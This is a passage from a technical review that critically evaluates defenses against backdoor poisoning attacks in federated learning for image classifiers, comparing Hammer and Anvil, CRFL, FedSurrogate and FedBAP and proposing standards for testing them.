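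An attacker can evade an anvil alone by keeping its changes smaller than δ₁, or a hammer alone by making them larger than δ₂. To evade both, the size of the change, δ, has to lie between δ₂ and δ₁. If δ₂ is 2 and δ₁ is 5, an attack with δ = 3 gets past both defenses. If δ₂ is 5 and δ₁ is 2, no attack does, because the anvil stops every change above 2 and the hammer stops every change below 5. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pairs of defenses leave no gap. By the same reasoning, combining two defenses of the same type, such as fine-tuning and pruning, adds little protection.

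Their hammer fine-tunes the global model on 2,000 clean images, starting with a high learning rate. The high rate often made the gradients grow large enough to destroy the model, so the hammer also limits their size.

### Tests with 20 clients

The attacker in these tests knows the defense, its settings and every honest client's update before sending its own. The attacker either enlarges its updates as far as it usefully can or moves them towards the honest ones until the server accepts them, depending on the defense. Few real attackers would know this much, but a defense that withstands this attacker should also withstand weaker versions of it.

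The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. Multi-Metrics ranks updates by three measures of distance from the others and averages the best 30%. Median of means averages the updates within random groups of clients, then takes the median of the group averages for each parameter. The ASR and accuracy with fine-tuning are for eight malicious clients, or for the number that broke the defense if that was smaller.

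| Anvil | Malicious clients needed, anvil alone | Malicious clients needed, with fine-tuning | ASR with fine-tuning | Accuracy with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

Fine-tuning without an anvil failed against a single malicious client, with an ASR of 87%. With eight malicious clients, every defense used alone had an ASR above 98%, so the first three pairs are a large improvement.

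"More than 8" is generous, because Fenaux and colleagues seem to count a defense as broken only when the ASR passes 50%. At 35.5%, the attacker still gets its label about one time in three. They also call the loss of accuracy minimal, but the FLAME pair was about ten percentage points less accurate than an undefended model (84.6%) and about five less accurate than FLAME alone. On CIFAR-10 with Dirichlet α = 0.5, the three pairs had ASRs of 13% to 38%.

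They also tested four older attacks with eight malicious clients. The fixed patch, the split pattern and Neurotoxin had ASRs of about 4% or less against all three pairs. Model replacement reached 22% against the Krum pair.

Median of means did not stop an attack by two clients whose updates were far longer than any honest one, which conflicts with the theory that an anvil stops every change above δ₁. The attack succeeded because the clients shifted the median slightly in every parameter. In a model with ten million parameters, a shift of 0.001 in each adds up to a change of length 3.2. Some anvils therefore limit large changes but do not stop them, and fine-tuning did not make up for this.

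The tests of the pairs reused the attacks designed for each anvil. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on the anvil is also the best attack on the pair, since in both cases the attacker wants the largest change that the server will accept. This is true only if the size of the change alone determines whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. An attacker might instead make a smaller change to weights that clean training hardly affects. Neurotoxin uses a similar approach to survive honest clients' training, but the tests did not include a version adapted to the fine-tuning step.

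Fenaux and colleagues also claim more in the abstract than their experiments support. They write that single defenses and poorly matched combinations "are easily broken", and in the introduction they count 13 of them. They ran their attacks on seven and expect the other six to fail for similar reasons.

### The return of clean data

By default, the fine-tuning images make up 4% of the training data, which is 20 times as many examples as FLTrust uses. Fenaux and colleagues suggest a range of 1% to 4%, and larger sets helped very little. They drew the images from the same distribution as the clients' data and did not test a biased set, which is an important omission because FLTrust did so badly with one.

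The server has to decide when to stop fine-tuning without being able to measure the ASR. It could keep the model with the highest clean accuracy, which had an ASR below 50% in all 12 tested combinations of defense and number of attackers. This worked with data that matched the clients' data, and a biased dataset might lead the server to choose a different model.

The three successful pairs also need most clients to be honest. Adding fine-tuning to the anvil therefore adds a condition, but it improves protection against an informed attacker.

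### A guarantee within a limit

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, prove a guarantee instead of relying only on tests. Their defense, short for Certifiably Robust Federated Learning, does not compare clients and needs no clean training data. It works on the global model in three steps:

1. After aggregation, the server shortens the whole model, rather than each client update, if its length exceeds a limit ρ.
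2. It adds random Gaussian noise to every parameter and sends the noisy model to the clients. It repeats both steps every round, except that it adds no noise in the last one.
3. When training ends, it makes many noisy copies of the model. Each copy classifies the input, and the label with the most votes wins.

The first two steps limit how much an attack can affect the final model. Two models of length at most ρ can be no more than 2ρ apart, and the noise in later rounds makes a training run with the attack harder to tell apart from one without it. If a label wins the vote by a wide enough margin, the attack's remaining effect cannot change the winner.

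Suppose 1,000 copies vote and the server accepts an error probability of α = 0.001 for each estimate. (This α has nothing to do with the Dirichlet parameter.) The server allows for sampling error by moving each vote share by √(ln(1/α) / (2 × 1,000)), or about 5.9 percentage points:

| Votes for the top two labels | Lowest plausible share, first label | Highest plausible share, second label | Outcome |
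|---|---|---|---|
| 700 and 200 | 64.1% | 25.9% | Prediction with a certificate |
| 520 and 450 | 46.1% | 50.9% | No prediction |

For each input x that passes, the server also calculates a radius, RAD(x). The certificate has this form:

if ‖Δ‖ < RAD(x), then prediction after the attack = prediction without the attack

Here Δ is the total change the attackers made to the inputs and labels of their training examples. It is not a client update. The radius also depends on the number of attackers, the share of examples they poison and the number of training rounds. In practice, the server's operator knows only the number of training rounds and has to assume upper limits for the others.

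Within those limits, the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the defense. But several attacks in this report lie outside them:

- Xie and colleagues assume that each malicious client attacks once and that all of them do so in the same round, using model replacement. This leaves out multi-shot attacks.
- Their attackers train on altered examples and enlarge the result. A client that edits its model's weights directly need not fit this description.
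- The certificate promises the same answer as without the attack, which may not be the right answer. IBA's trigger partly works on an honestly trained model, so a certificate could confirm a wrong label.

More noise can widen the protection, but it also lowers the model's accuracy. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against a stronger attack called F3BA. Enough noise to stop this attack in most rounds reduced the model's accuracy by nearly half compared with FedAvg. With 1,000 copies, voting also requires 1,000 runs of the model for every prediction. However, CRFL should work with secure aggregation because the server never has to read an individual update.

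### FedSurrogate compares selected layers

Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, try to reduce the number of honest clients that a detector rejects. Their argument is that a backdoor mostly affects a few layers of the network, so comparing whole models hides it among millions of harmless parameters. Each round has three stages:

1. For each layer, the server measures how much the directions of the client updates differ. It takes the five layers with the most disagreement and uses only these to group the clients. It trusts the largest group if that group contains more than half of the clients.
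2. It gives every client a score for how well its model fits the average direction of training, and averages the score over all rounds so far. It uses these scores to remove outliers from the trusted group and to rescue some of the clients outside it.
3. For each client it still considers malicious, it replaces the five selected layers with those of the most similar trusted client. It keeps the other layers but gives the result a weight of 0.3. Rescued clients have a weight of 0.7 and trusted ones a weight of 1.

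If there are 16 honest clients and four malicious ones, and the server identifies all of them correctly, the weights add up to 16 + 4 × 0.3 = 17.2. The malicious clients' remaining layers then have about 7% of the total weight, down from 20%. This remaining weight is harmless only if the backdoor is in the layers that the server replaced.

The server selects five layers even when nobody attacks. If clients have different classes, the last layer may differ most for that reason alone, so the "critical" layers don't necessarily contain a backdoor. For the second stage, Abacha and colleagues write that honest clients have high scores, but their rule reinstates suspects with low scores and removes trusted clients with high ones, so one of the two descriptions must be reversed.

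The main tests used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and all 20 took part in every round. The attacks were a fixed patch, a split pattern and Neurotoxin. The table shows averages over the three attacks on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5.

| Defense | ASR | Accuracy | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 81.9% | 90.1% | None |
| FLAME | 1.8% | 83.3% | 31.9% |
| FedSurrogate | 1.8% | 87.7% | 7.5% |

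FedSurrogate was as effective as FLAME and flagged far fewer honest clients. Its false-positive rate was about 1% on the two simpler datasets and at most 9.1% across the main tests. Against Neurotoxin on CIFAR-100, FoolsGold flagged 1.0% of honest clients and found 99.8% of the malicious ones, while FedSurrogate flagged 7.9% and found 98.8%. This contradicts the paper's claim that FedSurrogate always had the lowest false-positive rate.

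An attack called LP, which poisons only the layers that matter most for the backdoor, raised FedSurrogate's false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 16.4%. Accuracy fell to 84.7%, but the ASR was only 1.1%. Abacha and colleagues also designed two adaptive attacks that made malicious updates point in similar directions to honest ones, in either all layers or selected layers. Both had an ASR below 3%. These tests used the same share of malicious clients, so they do not show what an adaptive attacker could do with more malicious clients.

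Even the plain patch succeeded when there were enough attackers. The ASR was below 1.6% with up to 35% of clients malicious, but rose to 15% at 40% and 75% at 45%. The defense can fail even when most clients are honest, because the trusted group needs at least 11 of the 20 clients. At 45%, exactly 11 clients are honest, so if one of them looks unusual, any group that large must include a malicious client.

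Two choices in the experiments may have made detection easier. Malicious clients trained for five passes over their data and honest clients for two, which tends to make malicious updates more distinctive. Abacha and colleagues also chose the threshold for rescuing clients by comparing settings on CIFAR-10, where they knew which clients were malicious. At the strictest setting, the defense flagged about 25% of honest clients, so an operator who cannot tune the threshold this way may get a much worse result.

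### FedBAP trains against a reconstructed trigger

The defense that Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FedBAP*, propose does not reject anyone. BAP stands for benign adversarial perturbation, a pattern that clients add to their own images to make the model less sensitive to a trigger. It resembles FLIP but combines the clients' searches:

1. At a fixed round, each client looks for a small area of the image where a pattern can make the global model give a chosen label. It tries every label and keeps the smallest area that works.
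2. The server averages these areas and keeps the pixels with an average of at least 0.5.
3. Each client searches for a pattern in the shared area that changes the model's internal response as much as possible.
4. In every later round, clients train on images with this pattern and the correct labels, and then on their ordinary images. The server adjusts the strength of the first kind of training as the clients' losses change.

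The table shows the average ASR over the last 20 rounds on CIFAR-10, with uneven client data and 10% of clients malicious. Accuracy is for the fixed-patch test.

| Defense | Fixed patch | LP | A3FL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 97.9% | 91.3% | 100% | 85.8% |
| FLIP | 4.4% | 8.6% | 100% | 86.0% |
| FLAME | 93.4% | 95.6% | 100% | 78.0% |
| FedBAP | 1.6% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 90.0% |

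The result for A3FL is impressive because FLIP had no effect on that attack. On Fashion-MNIST, FedBAP also kept the ASR below 1% against a fixed patch and two attacks that optimize their triggers, A3FL and CerP.

FedBAP's higher accuracy is less convincing. Yan and colleagues attribute it to more robust training, but FedBAP's clients also trained much more than FedAvg's. After round 100, each selected client made ten passes over images with the pattern in addition to the two ordinary passes that FedAvg uses. On Fashion-MNIST, FedBAP was 1.7 points less accurate than FedAvg in the patch test.

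The search for the area takes 100 passes over a client's data for each of the ten labels, or 1,000 passes in all. In the same experiment, an average client takes part in 20 of the 200 rounds and makes 40 ordinary passes in total. Companies or hospitals could perhaps run this search, but it would be a heavy load for a phone.

FedBAP also assumes that the trigger fits in one small area and stays there. The clients search for this area only once, so an attacker who starts later or moves the trigger might evade the defense. The paper reports no tests of semantic, edge-case or split triggers, or of an attack designed to defeat FedBAP. Malicious clients can lie about the area. If 40% of clients are malicious and report that a pixel is not part of it, the honest clients' average for that pixel has to be at least 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, for the server to keep it.

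The right strength for the training also depends on the attack. When Yan and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients from 10% to 40%, they raised the step that controls this strength from 1 to 1.5 for LP and to 3 for A3FL. With 40% of clients malicious, A3FL's backdoor tended to return at steps below 3, while a step of 4 reduced accuracy. A real server would have to choose the step without knowing which attack to expect.

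It is also unclear how uneven the client data were. Yan and colleagues treat a parameter value of 1.0 as IID, 0.9 as uneven and 0.5 as more uneven, but in both usual schemes a value of 1.0 gives uneven data.

### What a test of generality needs

Designers who claim that a defense is general should test it against attacks they did not have in mind when they built it. FLIP's results against the fixed patch and LP did not indicate that it would fail against A3FL. Designers should also choose every setting before these tests and leave it unchanged.

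A defense should also be tested against adaptive attacks, preferably by people who did not design it. A successful attack shows that the defense has a weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was poor. Attackers should be free to do less as well as more, for example by training for fewer passes over their data. *Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine defenses that try to detect malicious clients. When each client had data from only two classes, FLAME failed against attackers that trained for one pass per round but worked when they trained for three or more.

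The tests should cover several levels of uneven data. Ye and colleagues made client data gradually more uneven and found that each of the three best defenses, FLAME, FreqFed and FLShield, failed beyond some point. FLAME stopped working on CIFAR-10 when α fell below about 0.4. The best pair in *Hammer and Anvil* includes FLAME, and its only test on uneven data used α = 0.5, just above that limit.

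The dataset also affected how well the defenses worked. Almost every defense failed on CINIC-10, which has the same number of classes as CIFAR-10 but 4.5 times as many images and more variety among them. Adding different amounts of noise to clients' images made little difference to the results, but Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this is a poor substitute for real differences between images.

Tests of a defense should include some rounds without attackers. If 1% of a large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients at random, about 90% of rounds contain only honest clients. Experimenters should also test the defense over a full training run without an attack and report the model's accuracy and the share of clients rejected. This would show whether the defense always rejects some clients, even when all of them are honest.

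Accuracy for clients with rare data should be measured separately. Suppose a class makes up 1% of the test data and only two clients have examples of it. If the server always rejects those two clients, the model may never learn the class, but overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. FedSurrogate's false-positive rate does not reveal this problem either. Because FedSurrogate carries scores over from round to round, the same honest clients could lose influence repeatedly.

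The table compares the four defenses with these requirements. For CRFL, it mostly describes what the guarantee covers.

| Requirement | *Hammer and Anvil* pairs | CRFL | FedSurrogate | FedBAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks not used in design | Four older attacks, ASR up to 22% | Stopping F3BA cost nearly half of accuracy | Mostly the attacks it was designed for | A3FL, LP and CerP, but with some settings changed by attack |
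| Adaptive attacks | Strong, but designed for the anvil alone | Covered only within the bound | Two, by its designers | None reported |
| Levels of uneven data | IID and α = 0.5 | No comparison between clients | IID and α = 0.5 | Three, poorly defined |
| Rounds without attackers | No results reported | Noise affects these rounds too | Tested FedAvg only | No results reported |
| Accuracy for clients with rare data | Not reported | Not covered | Not reported | Not reported |

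Ye and colleagues doubt that better detection can solve the problem of very uneven data. They suggest personalized federated learning, in which each client keeps part of the model to itself or fine-tunes the shared model on its own data. This could weaken a backdoor without the server identifying who planted it. But each client would need enough clean data of its own, and their experiments do not test the idea.
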